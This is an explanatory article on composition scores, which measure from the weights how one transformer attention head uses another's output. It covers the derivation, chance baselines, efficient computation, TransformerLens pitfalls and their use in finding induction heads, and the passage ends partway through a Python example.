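# Q-, K- and V-composition scores for attention heads in transformers

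## How one attention head reads another's output

Composition scores are three numbers that estimate, from a transformer's weights alone, how strongly one attention head uses the output of an earlier one. A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's large language models. It processes text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words), and its attention heads carry information from one token's position to another's. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced the scores in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), where they tried to reverse-engineer very small transformers into steps a person can follow. They argued that depth is useful because heads can build on other heads, and that without this a two-layer model made only of attention would be a one-layer model with extra heads. They used the scores mainly to find induction heads,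 which continue a repeated passage by copying what came next the first time.

There are three scores because a head takes in information through three inputs: its queries, keys and values. Their formulas follow from a little algebra involving only a few parts of the transformer.

### The residual stream and the four matrices of a head

A transformer keeps a vector of d numbers, called the residual stream, at each token position. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, d is 768. The vector starts as the token's embedding, a vector that represents the token, to which GPT-2 adds a second vector that encodes the position. Each component then "reads" from the stream by multiplying the current vector by a weight matrix to get its input, and "writes" to the stream by adding its result back. At any depth, the stream is the sum of its starting value and everything earlier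 components wrote, so we can ask how much of a later component's input came from a particular earlier one.

A head has four weight matrices. W_Q, W_K and W_V each have 64 rows and 768 columns in GPT-2 small, and compress a stream vector into 64 numbers. W_O has 768 rows and 64 columns and expands 64 numbers back to the full width. Writing x_i for the stream vector at position i, the head works as follows:

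1. It computes a query W_Q x_i at the current position and a key W_K x_j at every position j up to and including the current one.
2. The dot product of query and key, divided by 8 (the square root of 64), is the attention score of the pair. A softmax function turns the scores into positive weights A_ij that sum to one over j.
3. It computes a value W_V x_j at each of those positions, averages the values with the weights A_ij, multiplies the average by W_O and adds the result to the stream at position i.

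The attention score is x_i^T W_Q^T W_K x_j (leaving aside the division by 8), and the output is the sum over j of A_ij W_O W_V x_j. The four matrices act only in pairs, so Elhage and colleagues describe a head by two products, the QK matrix W_QK = W_Q^T W_K and the OV matrix W_OV = W_O W_V. Both are 768 × 768. Running a model with these products would be inefficient, since each has 589,824 entries while its two factors together have 98,304. The products are useful for analysis because they don't depend on the choice of coordinates for the head's 64 internal dimensions, which is arbitrary. For example, applying the same rotation to the queries and keys changes W_Q and W_K but leaves W_QK and every attention score unchanged.

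Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, describe the QK matrix as capturing "where" information comes from and the OV matrix as capturing "what" the head moves. W_QK takes two residual stream vectors and returns a single number, while W_OV takes one residual stream vector and returns another vector.

Elhage and colleagues use a thought experiment to justify studying the QK and OV matrices separately. They imagine running an attention-only model once to record every attention weight, then running it again with those weights held fixed. The output of the second run is a linear function of the tokens, and the only weight matrices it still uses are the OV matrices, the embedding and the final output matrix. A LessWrong tutorial, *explaining the transformer circuits framework by example*, shows what each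 matrix does in a one-head model small enough to check by eye, which learned to output the largest integer in a short list. When the calculation included the position encodings, the QK matrix gave larger integers more attention, and the OV matrix raised the output score of whichever integer the head attended to.

### Why two heads can avoid interacting

Both products have rank at most 64, because everything passes through a 64-number bottleneck. Whatever a head writes to the stream therefore lies within the 64-dimensional subspace spanned by the columns of W_O. When a head reads from the stream, its keys depend on at most 64 directions, and any vector perpendicular to all of them produces a key of zero. The same holds for queries and values, each with its own set of directions.

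If the directions one head writes to are all perpendicular to the directions from which a later head forms its keys, then the 64 × 64 matrix W_K W_O is zero, where W_K comes from the later head and W_O from the earlier one. The earlier head's output then cannot affect those keys directly. A 768-dimensional stream can contain twelve mutually perpendicular 64-dimensional subspaces. Elhage and colleagues put typical head widths at between a tenth and a hundredth of the stream's width, and conclude that heads "can easily avoid significant interaction".

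GPT-2 small has 144 heads, whose outputs would fill 9,216 dimensions if none of them overlapped, but the residual stream has only 768. Some pairs of heads must therefore overlap, whether or not the overlap is useful. Interaction between two heads is a matter of degree, and a measure of it has to separate overlap produced by training from overlap caused by the limited number of dimensions.

### The three kinds of composition

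Take a writer head in one layer and a reader head in a later one. At position i the writer adds the vector W_OV u_i to the stream, where u_i is the average of the stream vectors it attended to from there, weighted by its attention. Call everything else in the stream at that position b_i, so that x_i = b_i + W_OV u_i, and likewise at position j. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, substitutes this split into the reader's attention score. The score is linear in each of its two vectors, so it breaks exactly into four terms. Here W_QK belongs to the reader and W_OV to the writer:

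```
x_i^T W_QK x_j  =   b_i^T  W_QK  b_j                   writer absent
                  + b_i^T (W_QK W_OV) u_j              key side
                  + b_j^T (W_QK^T W_OV) u_i            query side
                  + u_i^T (W_OV^T W_QK W_OV) u_j       both sides
```

The matrices are fixed once training ends, but the vectors b and u change with every text. In the key-side term, the writing head's output at position j affects whether the reading head attends to j. This is K-composition, and the matrix W_QK W_OV governs it. In the query-side term, the writing head's output at position i affects which positions the reading head attends to from i. This is Q-composition, and W_QK^T W_OV governs it. The transpose swaps the query and key sides of W_QK. Without it, the formula would give K-composition again.

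The both-sides term compares the writer's output at one position with its output at another. Wang gives a reason why this term does not need a fourth score. When each product is divided by the sizes of the matrices in it, the both-sides figure can never exceed the key-side or the query-side figure, so the term vanishes if either of those is zero. Across all 9,504 writer–reader pairs in GPT-2 small, the both-sides figure was at most 0.35 times the smaller of the other two. These comparisons leave out the sizes of the weights, so a writer with very large weights could still contribute a sizeable both-sides term on some text, because its matrix enters that term twice.

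V-composition comes from the same split applied to the reader's output. With r and w marking the matrices and attention weights of reader and writer, the output at position i is

```
sum over j of  A^r_ij W_OV^r x_j
   =   sum over j of  A^r_ij W_OV^r b_j
     + sum over j of  A^r_ij (W_OV^r W_OV^w) u_j
```

Since u_j is an average of the vectors at positions k with weights A^w_jk, the last line is a sum over k with weights (A^r A^w)_ik. This has the same form as the output of a single head with attention pattern A^r A^w and OV matrix W_OV^r W_OV^w. Elhage and colleagues call this a virtual attention head. The writer moves information from k to j and the reader moves it from j to i, so the pair acts like one head that moves it from k to i.

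Q- and K-composition change the reader's attention scores, which then go through the softmax, and no single head with fixed matrices reproduces the result. In the first layer, a score between positions i and j can depend only on the tokens at i and j and their positions. With K-composition, the reader's score can also depend on a token at a third position k that the writer attended to from j. For example, the reader can pick out j because of the token next to it. Because scores at different positions compete in the softmax, a large key-side term at j increases attention there only if the scores at other positions do not rise as much.

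A virtual head can give a model a new function without taking up a whole attention head. Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that attend to the previous token but none that attend two tokens back, and suggested that virtual heads may already provide whatever benefit that would bring. Exercises published alongside their paper in the Transformer Circuits Thread show how, using two previous-token heads, each four dimensions wide, in a 16-dimensional residual stream. The earlier head copies four dimensions of the preceding token. The later head copies three more and uses its fourth to copy a dimension that the earlier head had already moved. Seven of the eight dimensions therefore copy from one token back, and the eighth gives the model a narrow virtual head that copies from two tokens back.

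Virtual heads are also numerous, since the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of layers and the number of three-head chains grows with the cube. Even so, when Elhage and colleagues froze the attention patterns in a two-layer model and removed every path through two heads in succession, the model's predictions changed only slightly. They speculated that virtual heads would matter more in larger models.

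### An example of each kind

GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traces how the model does this, which involves two kinds of composition. One is V-composition, in which a later head moves information that an earlier head wrote. Here, a head at the second "John" attends to the first and writes a signal that the name has already occurred. A later head at the final "to" attends to the second "John" and copies that signal to its own position. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) uses this link as its example of V-composition.

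The signal then enters the queries of a third group of heads, which copy names into the prediction. This is Q-composition, and it steers those heads' attention away from "John" and toward "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues tested the link by replacing what the signal-carrying heads contribute to those queries with what the same heads produce on a sentence with three unrelated names. This reduced the model's preference for "Mary" over "John".

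*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) includes an example that helps illustrate K-composition. Given the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". Some heads copy information from the first "Aunt" to the next position, so the residual stream at "Sally" contains the information that this is an aunt's name. Other heads, working at the second "Aunt", find "Sally" because its key contains that information. When the researchers suppressed the information only on the key side, the model switched to generic aunt names. The example illustrates the key-side route but doesn't prove that one head feeds another directly, because in a model of this size the information may pass through other components in between.

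One can also cut each of the three routes separately in the same model. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained a model with two layers and one head per layer on a simplified version of the Mary-and-John task, then subtracted the first head's output from the second head's query, key or value input in turn. Accuracy dropped by about 100 percent for queries, 93 percent for values and 27 percent for keys. The ranking shows that the routes serve different functions, but the sizes of the drops are harder to interpret. Guessing between the two names would be right half the time, so accuracy near zero means that the subtraction pushed the model toward the wrong name as well as removing information. The head and the stream also have eight dimensions each, so the head lacks the room to avoid interaction that heads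 in ordinary models have.

### What the derivation leaves out

The algebra covers only the direct path from writer to reader. Any layers in between may also read the writer's output and pass on something computed from it. These indirect contributions are included in b_i, which the expansion treats as unrelated to the writer.

Layer normalization is a second omission. Before a component reads the stream, most transformers subtract the vector's mean, divide by its standard deviation, and apply a learned scale and offset. The subtraction, scale and offset are the same for every text, so one can fold them into the neighbouring weights. One can't do the same with the division, because the standard deviation varies with the position and the text. For a given pair of positions, the division scales all four terms of the attention score by the same factor, so their proportions stay the same. But it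 can distort comparisons between positions and, as Elhage and colleagues point out, between paths through different layers.

Many newer models use rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by an amount that depends on its token's position. In the dot product, the two rotations combine into one that depends only on the distance between the tokens. The matrix between query and key therefore changes with that distance, and W_QK as defined above is exact only at distance zero.

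The largest omission is the MLP layers, the blocks of neurons that follow attention in each layer of an ordinary transformer and hold about two-thirds of its parameters. Each neuron applies a nonlinear function to its input, so no fixed matrix describes a path from one head through an MLP to another. Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by studying models without MLPs, but GPT-2 small relies on them. When Wang, Variengien and colleagues removed almost any single MLP layer, the model still handled the Mary-and-John sentences well, but it could no longer do the task when they removed every MLP layer after the first.

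## Computing the scores and comparing them with chance

A composition score reduces a matrix such as W_QK W_OV to one number. One could count the directions that get through from writer to reader, and a LessWrong post on measuring composition, *formalizing composition*, starts from that idea. The count doesn't work on trained weights, which are almost never exactly perpendicular, so nearly every pair would get the top score. Elhage and colleagues instead take the Frobenius norm of the product (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and divide it by the norms of the two matrices that went into it:

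```
score = ||M W_OV||_F / ( ||M||_F ||W_OV||_F )

Q-composition:   M = W_QK^T   of the reader
K-composition:   M = W_QK     of the reader
V-composition:   M = W_OV     of the reader
```

The W_OV in the numerator always belongs to the writer. The division cancels the overall size of the weights, so doubling every entry of the writer's W_O doubles what the writer adds to the stream but leaves all three scores unchanged. A high score means that the two heads' directions match well, even if the writer's contribution is tiny.

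### The score as an average of squared cosines

Any matrix splits into perpendicular input directions, perpendicular output directions, and a strength (a singular value) that links each input to its output. Write the reader matrix as M = Σ σ_k t_k r_k^T, so that it reads along the unit vectors r_k with strengths σ_k. Write the writer's matrix as W_OV = Σ s_l w_l c_l^T, so that it writes along the unit vectors w_l with strengths s_l. Their product is

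```
M W_OV = Σ_k Σ_l  σ_k s_l (r_k · w_l)  t_k c_l^T
```

The dot product r_k · w_l is the cosine of the angle θ_kl between a direction the reader reads and a direction the writer writes. The t_k are perpendicular to one another and so are the c_l, so the squared norm of the product is the sum of the squared coefficients. Dividing by the squared norms of M and W_OV, which are Σ σ_k² and Σ s_l², gives

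```
score² = Σ_k Σ_l  p_k q_l cos²θ_kl

p_k = σ_k² / Σ σ²        q_l = s_l² / Σ s²
```

Wang calls this the weighted-cosine identity. The weights p_k q_l are never negative and add up to 1, so the squared score is a weighted average of squared cosines. The score therefore lies between 0 and 1. It is 0 only when every direction the reader uses is perpendicular to every direction the writer uses.

A score of 1 requires both matrices to have only one direction and to share it, and real heads never score close to that. Suppose a reader and a writer in GPT-2 small use exactly the same 64-dimensional subspace, with equal strength in every direction. Each reading direction then matches one writing direction and is perpendicular to the other 63, so the squared score is 64 × (1/64)², or 1/64, and the score is 0.125. Heads can score higher only if they concentrate their weight on fewer directions.

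Nick Turner and Jack Strand proposed a different denominator to deal with this, described in *formalizing composition*. They divide by the largest norm the product could have given the two sets of singular values, which is the square root of Σ σ_i² s_i² with both sets sorted from largest to smallest. A pair then scores 1 whenever the reader and writer have the same directions in the same order of importance, regardless of the number of directions.

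The identity also explains why the K score uses W_QK even though the keys depend only on W_K. A head's W_K may read a direction that its queries never match. That direction has no effect on attention. As Wang points out, its singular value in W_QK is near zero, so it adds almost nothing to the score, whereas a score built from W_K alone would count it in full.

### An example in four dimensions

Suppose a residual stream has d = 4 and perpendicular unit vectors e1 to e4. The reader has W_QK = 3 e3 e1^T + e4 e2^T, so it reads e1 with strength 3 and e2 with strength 1 on the key side, and e3 with strength 3 and e4 with strength 1 on the query side. Its W_OV reads only e2 and e3. The writer has W_OV = e1 a^T + e4 b^T, where a and b are perpendicular unit vectors, so it writes to e1 and e4 with equal strength. The norms of W_QK and the writer's W_OV are √10 and √2, with product √20.

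```
K:   W_QK W_OV     =  3 e3 a^T      score  3/√20 ≈ 0.67
Q:   W_QK^T W_OV   =  e2 b^T        score  1/√20 ≈ 0.22
V:   W_OV^r W_OV   =  0             score  0
```

The identity gives the same numbers. The reader's two strengths, 3 and 1, become weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and the writer's weights are 0.5 each. On the key side the shared direction is e1, so the squared score is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. On the query side it is e4, so the squared score is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The heads share exactly one direction in each case, and the K score is three times the Q score only because the reader weights e1 more heavily than e4. Yamagiwa and colleagues consider this weighting a flaw.

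### The chance level

A score of 0.67 is less impressive than it looks, because even unrelated directions overlap considerably in four dimensions. We can measure this chance overlap by rotating the writer's output directions at random while keeping all the strengths fixed. For a randomly oriented unit vector, the squares of its d coordinates add up to one and all have the same average, which must be 1/d. Every cos²θ_kl therefore averages 1/d, and so does any weighted average of them. Wang proves that this holds exactly for any singular values. The corresponding score is 1/√d, which is 0.5 in the example, 0.036 in GPT-2 small, and 0.016 in Pythia-6.9B, an open model with d = 4,096. A score of 0.03 is below chance in GPT-2 small but almost twice the chance level in Pythia-6.9B.

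Elhage and colleagues estimated the chance score by simulation. By default, they subtracted the average score of random matrices with the same shapes, so a pair of heads at chance scores zero. If the random entries are drawn independently from a normal distribution, the matrices have no preferred orientation, and this baseline almost exactly matches Wang's. Subtracting an average doesn't show how much scores vary around it by chance.

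That spread depends on the singular values. A writer that puts all its weight on one direction may hit or miss the reader's main direction, while one that spreads its weight over 64 directions will get nearly the same score after any rotation. Wang gives the exact variance, which in terms of the weights p and q is

```
Var(score²) = 2 / ((d − 1)(d + 2)) × (Σ p_k² − 1/d) × (Σ q_l² − 1/d)

z = (score² − 1/d) / √Var(score²)
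```

The sum Σ p_k² is 1 when one direction has all the weight and 1/64 when 64 directions share the weight equally. In the example, the standard deviation of the squared score is 0.126, so the z-scores are +1.6 for K-composition and −1.6 for Q-composition. Neither z-score would be surprising for random directions. The V score of 0 has a z-score of −3 if the reader's W_OV weights e2 and e3 equally.

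In a wide stream with many directions, the spread is much narrower, so modest differences produce large z-scores. Wang reports a z-score of 15.7 for one pair in GPT-2 small, with L4H7 as the writer and L8H10 as the reader (L4H7 is head 7 of layer 4, counting from zero). A perfectly perpendicular pair with the same singular values would have a z-score of −36. These two figures imply a score of about 0.043, only a fifth above the chance level of 0.036. The z-score shows that random orientation can't explain the overlap, but not that the overlap is large or that the model uses it.

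In GPT-2 small, 89 percent of pairs lie more than two standard deviations from chance on K-composition (55 percent above and 34 percent below), so a high z-score does not make a pair unusual. To find exceptional pairs, Wang uses a second baseline, which compares each score with those of other pairs that have the same type of composition and the same number of layers between the heads. The comparison uses the median and the median absolute deviation because a few very strong pairs can inflate the standard deviation, by up to fivefold in some groups. Using the mean and standard deviation instead would have removed 61 percent of the pairs that Wang selected.

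With Turner and Strand's denominator, the average squared score under random rotation is 1/(d Σ p_i q_i). This differs from pair to pair, so no single chance level applies to a whole model. The z-score is the same with either denominator because rotation changes neither.

### Preparing the weights

Before computing any scores, one should fold layer normalization into the weights, apart from the division by the standard deviation. With γ and β for the learned scale and offset, sd(x) for the standard deviation of the vector's entries, and 1 for the vector of all ones, the operation and the adjusted matrices are

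```
LN(x)  =  (1/sd(x)) diag(γ) (I − 11^T/d) x  +  β

W_K   →   W_K diag(γ) (I − 11^T/d)        same for W_Q and W_V
W_O   →   (I − 11^T/d) W_O
```

Each layer has its own γ, so the reader's matrices and the writer's W_V must be scaled by different γs. The offset β only adds a constant to the queries, keys and values, which doesn't affect the scores. If the γ step is skipped, the angles are measured in a space where some coordinates are stretched relative to what the reader receives.

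The adjustment to W_O, called centering, removes whatever the head writes along the all-ones direction. Every reader subtracts the mean first, so none can receive that part. Centering leaves the numerator of the score unchanged and shrinks the denominator, so it raises the scores of writers that had weight in that direction. Models with RMSNorm, a common variant that doesn't subtract the mean, need the γ step but not centering. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that preprocessing changes scores substantially, so published scores are hard to compare unless each paper lists its preprocessing steps.

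As Wang notes, the remaining factor, 1/sd(x), can't change the ranking of different writers into the same reader.

### Avoiding the large products

Multiplying two 768 × 768 matrices takes about 450 million multiplications. Computing three scores this way for each of GPT-2 small's 9,504 writer–reader pairs takes about 10^13 operations. For Pythia-6.9B, it takes about 10^17, and storing the QK and OV matrices of all the heads takes 137 GB.

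Wang avoids this by using the four thin matrices of each head directly. The squared Frobenius norm of a matrix Y equals tr(Y^T Y), where tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. For K-composition, with W_Q and W_K from the reader and W_O and W_V from the writer,

```
||W_QK W_OV||_F²  =  tr( W_V^T W_O^T W_K^T W_Q  W_Q^T W_K W_O W_V )
                  =  tr( W_O^T W_K^T  (W_Q W_Q^T)  W_K W_O  (W_V W_V^T) )
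                  =  tr( X^T g_Q X g_V )

X = W_K W_O        g_Q = W_Q W_Q^T        g_V = W_V W_V^T
```

The second line moves W_V^T from the front of the chain to the back, which never changes a trace. It can change a Frobenius norm, and confusing the two caused a bug in Anthropic's original software. Every matrix in the last line is 64 × 64. X is the matrix that vanishes when the writer's output can't reach the reader's keys, and g_Q and g_V restore the strengths that X leaves out. The other two scores follow the same pattern:

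| Score | X | Squared norm of the product | Squared norm of M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q | W_Q W_O | tr(X^T g_K X g_V) | tr(g_Q g_K) |
| K | W_K W_O | tr(X^T g_Q X g_V) | tr(g_Q g_K) |
| V | W_V W_O | tr(X^T g_O X g_V) | tr(g_O g_V) |

In each row, g_V in the third column and W_O in X come from the writer, and everything else comes from the reader. Here g_K = W_K W_K^T and g_O = W_O^T W_O. The writer's squared norm is tr(g_O g_V), with both matrices taken from the writer. The derivation puts g_Q in the K row and g_K in the Q row, so the swap is not an error.

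Each g depends on one head, so a program can compute it once and reuse it for every pair. Forming X is then the step that takes the most computation, but it takes 144 times less than the full product in GPT-2 small and 1,024 times less in Pythia-6.9B. Wang reports that computing all three sets of scores takes 0.1 seconds for GPT-2 small and 14 seconds for Pythia-6.9B on one consumer graphics card. The results are exact, and the sums Σ p_k² and Σ q_l² for the z-scores come from the same small matrices.

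### What TransformerLens computes

The `all_composition_scores` method in TransformerLens, the standard open-source library for this kind of work, takes "Q", "K" or "V" and returns the scores for all pairs of heads. It implements the formula above without subtracting a baseline, so the user has to calculate the chance level separately.

TransformerLens treats residual stream vectors as rows and multiplies them by weights on the right, whereas Elhage and colleagues treat them as columns, a difference the library's *components* documentation notes. Its OV matrix, W_V W_O, is therefore the transpose of the one here, but its QK matrix, W_Q W_K^T, is the same because the individual W_Q and W_K are also transposed. As a result, in *HookedTransformer.py* the writer's OV matrix is on the left, and the transpose of QK appears in the K score instead of the Q score. The library's code is correct, but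 combining its matrices with formulas from the 2021 paper gives wrong scores that are easy to miss, because the calculation runs without an error and returns plausible numbers between 0 and 1.

The method in that file also returns zero for every pair in which the second head is not in a later layer than the first. These placeholders make up 11,232 of the 20,736 entries for GPT-2 small, and including them in an average or a histogram gives the wrong result.

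Version 3 of the library changed the default weights. The older `HookedTransformer` class folds layer normalization into the weights and centers them when it loads a model. Its replacement, `TransformerBridge`, keeps the weights as published unless the user calls `enable_compatibility_mode()`. `all_composition_scores` can therefore give different results for the same model, depending on how it was loaded. `TransformerBridge` also handles hybrid models, in which only some layers have attention. For these models, according to the TransformerLens *bridge module* documentation, the scores cover only the attention layers, and the list `layer_indices` gives each one's original layer number.

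### Tests for an implementation

The four-dimensional example catches most mistakes with transposes. Set a = e1 and b = e2, and let the reader's W_OV be e1 e2^T + e4 e3^T. Each common mistake then gives its own set of scores:

| What the code does | Q | K | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct formulas | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Transposes W_QK for K instead of Q | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Applies the column-vector formulas to row-convention matrices | 0 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
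| Multiplies writer by reader instead of reader by writer | 0.71 | 0 | 0.50 |

The same example tests the factored computation. With a head width of 2, the rows of W_Q are 3e3 and e4, and the rows of W_K are e1 and e2. Using g_K in place of g_Q gives a K score of 0.22. On a real model, the factored and direct results can be compared for a handful of pairs and should agree up to rounding error.

One can check the normalization with random rotations. If the writer's W_O is multiplied on the left by each of several hundred random rotations, the squared scores should average 1/d. Multiplying its W_V on the right by a rotation should leave the score unchanged, because that only affects what the writer reads.

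In a model whose layer normalization subtracts the mean, the adjusted W_Q, W_K and W_V should each give zero when multiplied by the all-ones vector, and each column of the adjusted W_O should sum to zero. The model's predictions should also stay the same after the adjustment if β has been folded into the biases.

A freshly initialized model provides a check on the z-scores because its weights have no learned structure. In such models, Wang found 2 to 3 percent of pairs above +2 and a similar share below −2, about what a normal distribution predicts. Working code should reproduce Wang's results for trained GPT-2 small with folded and centered weights, where 55 percent of pairs were above +2 and 34 percent below −2 for K-composition. The corresponding shares were 61 and 27 percent for Q-composition, and 25 and 65 percent for V-composition.

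## Using the scores to find induction heads

Suppose a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry" again. An induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Potter" next. To do this, it has to attend from the second "Harry" back to "Potter", the token after the first "Harry". If we write A for "Harry" and B for "Potter", the sequence is A B … A.

A head in the first layer can't do this reliably. Its attention scores depend only on the two tokens involved and their positions, so at the second A it can find the first A, but nothing at B shows that A came just before it. Elhage and colleagues found that one-layer models use a cruder method, in which heads attend to earlier tokens that could plausibly follow the current one and copy them. This helps with common word pairs but not with pairs new to the model.

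### How the circuit works

An induction circuit needs two heads, a previous-token head in one layer and an induction head in a later one:

1. At B, the previous-token head attends to A, one position back, and adds a vector to the stream that encodes "the token before this one was A".
2. At the second A, the induction head computes a query from the current token, A.
3. At B, the induction head computes a key, part of which comes from the vector that the previous-token head added. Query and key both encode A, so the attention score is high.
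4. The induction head's OV matrix copies B from there to the second A, which raises the model's prediction of B.

Step 3 is K-composition. In the expansion of the attention score, it is the key-side term b_i^T (W_QK W_OV) u_j, where i is the position of the second A and j is the position of B. The vector u_j is the stream vector at the first A, because the previous-token head attends there, and b_i includes x_A, the embedding of the second A. The term is therefore roughly x_A^T (W_QK W_OV) x_A. For the circuit to work with any token, W_QK W_OV must give a large positive number when the embeddings on both sides are the same and a smaller number when they differ. The K-composition score measures only the relative size of this matrix, so a high score identifies candidate pairs, and a separate test is needed to check whether the matrix matches tokens in this way.

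Models that store position vectors in the residual stream can also have induction heads that don't rely on previous-token heads. A head in an earlier layer attends from the second A to the first and copies the first A's position vector, which the induction head turns into a query for the next position. This is Q-composition, because the copied vector enters the query. According to the exercises in the Transformer Circuits Thread, models with rotary position encoding can't copy position vectors, because W_V never receives them. GPT-2 small does store position vectors, so a head there could perform induction with unremarkable K-composition scores.

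### The two-layer model of 2021

Elhage and colleagues first applied the scores to a two-layer model without MLPs. The models in their paper typically had 12 heads of width 64 in each layer, which gives 144 pairs of a first-layer head and a second-layer head. They added position vectors only to the inputs of W_Q and W_K, not to the residual stream. Heads therefore could not copy position information, which left K-composition with a previous-token head as the natural way to build an induction head.

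Their diagram showed significant K-composition between one first-layer head and several second-layer heads, and no significant Q- or V-composition. The first-layer head attended mainly to the previous token, and less to the current token and the token two positions back. Most other heads did not seem to take part in composition, so the researchers could focus on what those few second-layer heads were doing.

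On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, those heads often attended to a token that had followed an earlier copy of the current token. A single well-known paragraph is weak evidence, so Elhage and colleagues also ran the model on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Knowing which words usually go together doesn't help there, but the heads still attended to the token after the previous occurrence of the current one. When the current token had not occurred before, they attended to a special start token. The researchers plotted attention weights multiplied by the length of the value vector, because a head that attends to the start token moves very little information from it.

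They then tested the mechanism in the weights. If the explanation is right, two matrices should have a particular structure:

```
matching:   W_E^T W_QK W_OV W_E     W_QK from the induction head,
                                    W_OV from the previous-token head
copying:    W_U W_OV W_E            W_OV from the induction head
```

W_E is the embedding matrix and W_U is the output matrix, which turns a stream vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The matching matrix should give high values when the two tokens are the same, and the copying matrix should make each token raise its own score. Elhage and colleagues summarized both properties by the signs of the matrices' eigenvalues. A positive eigenvalue means some combination of tokens increases itself. Random matrices have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, but all the induction heads were at the positive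 extreme for both matrices. This is strong evidence but not proof, since a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still make some tokens lower their own scores.

Elhage and colleagues noted that the eigenvalue test might seem circular, because they had chosen these heads for their large K-composition and then examined the K-composition matrix. They correctly replied that a large matrix need not have positive eigenvalues, and that the selection didn't favour heads whose OV matrices copy. Reversing the sign of every entry in a head's W_Q reverses the sign of every eigenvalue of the matching matrix but leaves the composition score unchanged, and the induction head's OV matrix doesn't enter its K score.

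The researchers also used their frozen-attention test of virtual heads to check for V-composition too thinly spread to show up in any one pair. It took three runs:

1. They ran it normally and saved all the attention patterns.
2. They ran it with those patterns fixed and saved each head's output, but added none of the outputs to the stream. The predictions in this run depend on the token embeddings alone.
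3. They ran it again with the same patterns and added the saved outputs to the stream. No head had read another head's output when it produced them, so this run includes every head's individual contribution but no virtual heads.

All the virtual heads together account for the small gap in prediction error between the third run and the full model. The test keeps the attention patterns fixed, so it does not measure Q- or K-composition.

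### The error in the original diagram

After publication, Elhage and colleagues found an error in the diagram. To save time, their software had moved a factor from one end of a matrix product to the other, which preserves the trace but not the Frobenius norm. For K-composition, with W_Q and W_K from the reader and W_O and W_V from the writer, the result was

```
intended:   || W_Q^T W_K W_O W_V ||_F

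computed:   || W_K W_O W_V W_Q^T ||_F   or   || W_V W_Q^T W_K W_O ||_F
```

Both faulty versions contain W_V W_Q^T, which doesn't appear in the intended product. This term compares the directions the writer reads from with the directions the reader's queries use. So the faulty score was high only if the writer's output reached the reader's keys and the writer also read from directions the reader's queries use. An induction circuit meets both conditions. The previous-token head reads the identity of the token at the first A, and the induction head's query does the same at the second. Elhage and colleagues concluded that they had accidentally built a measure that responds very strongly to induction pairs and filters out other composition.

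The four-dimensional example shows the difference. The reader has W_QK = 3 e3 e1^T + e4 e2^T, which links e3 in the queries to e1 in the keys with a combined strength of 3. The writer, which reads along a and b, has W_OV = e1 a^T + e4 b^T. The intended product is 3 e3 a^T, whose norm is 3 for any choice of a. The faulty norm depends on a and b:

| Directions the writer reads | Intended numerator | Faulty numerator |
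|---|---|---|
| a = e3, b = e1 | 3 | 3 |
| a = e2, b = e1 | 3 | 0 |

With a = e3, the writer gives the reader's keys the kind of information that the reader's queries use, as a previous-token head does for an induction head. With a = e2, the keys receive just as much from the writer, but from a direction the queries do not use. The faulty code would have reported no K-composition.

In the corrected diagram, K-composition with the previous-token head is as important as before, but there is more composition overall. The main addition is that two of the induction heads also rely on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens, so the original finding that they relied on only one first-layer head was wrong. The ablation of virtual heads doesn't use the faulty norm, so the evidence that V-composition matters little in this model still holds. The reply to the charge of circularity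 also holds, because reversing the sign of W_Q leaves the faulty norm unchanged too, although the faulty score was closer to a test for induction than its authors knew.

A head that attends more than one token back can make induction more precise. In the sequence X A B … X A, an induction head that matches only one token will attend from the second A to whatever followed any earlier A. If its query also encodes the token before the current one, and its key at B also encodes the token two places before B, then both contain X, and the head can attend more strongly to tokens that followed the whole pair X A. In other two-layer models, Elhage and colleagues saw heads that attend a little further back and suggested that this was their purpose. Such a circuit uses Q-composition as well as K-composition, so checking only K-composition scores would miss part of it.

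### Finding the heads in practice

In "Intro to Mech Interp", part of a four-to-five-week machine-learning course focused on AI safety called ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator), students search for induction heads by starting from the model's behaviour, whereas Elhage and colleagues started from the weights. According to *Opening the box*, arena-in-12-weeks' study guide to the exercise, they load a small two-layer attention-only model in TransformerLens, give it a block of random tokens followed by an exact copy, and check that its prediction error falls sharply in the copy.

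Each head gets two scores based on its attention pattern over a block of T tokens followed by a copy of that block. The previous-token score is the average attention from each position to the one before it. The induction score is the average attention from each token in the copy to the token that followed its first occurrence. That target is always T − 1 positions back, so an induction head produces a diagonal stripe at that distance.

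An attention pattern shows where a head reads but not whether the model depends on that head. Students therefore set a candidate head's output to zero and measure the prediction error on the copied block. They compare this with the error of the intact model and with the error after removing a head with a low induction score. Later they repeat the search on GPT-2 small, and they finish by examining the QK and OV matrices. Another guide, *ARENA week 4 • Intro to Mech Interp*, describes composition analysis as a way to check whether the earlier head writes to a subspace that the later one can read. It treats attention patterns as clues, and ablation and weight analysis as steps that can support a claim about the mechanism.

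The following code computes the two attention scores for a two-layer model and the K-composition score for every pair:

```
import torch
from transformer_lens import HookedTransformer

model = HookedTransformer.from_pretrained("attn-only-2l")
T = 50
block = torch.randint(0, model.cfg.d_vocab, (1, T))
start = torch.tensor([[model.tokenizer.bos_token_id]])
tokens = torch.cat([start, block, block], dim=1)
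_, cache = model.run_with_cache(tokens)

layer0 = cache["pattern", 0][0]      # head, reading position, source
layer1 = cache["pattern", 1][0]
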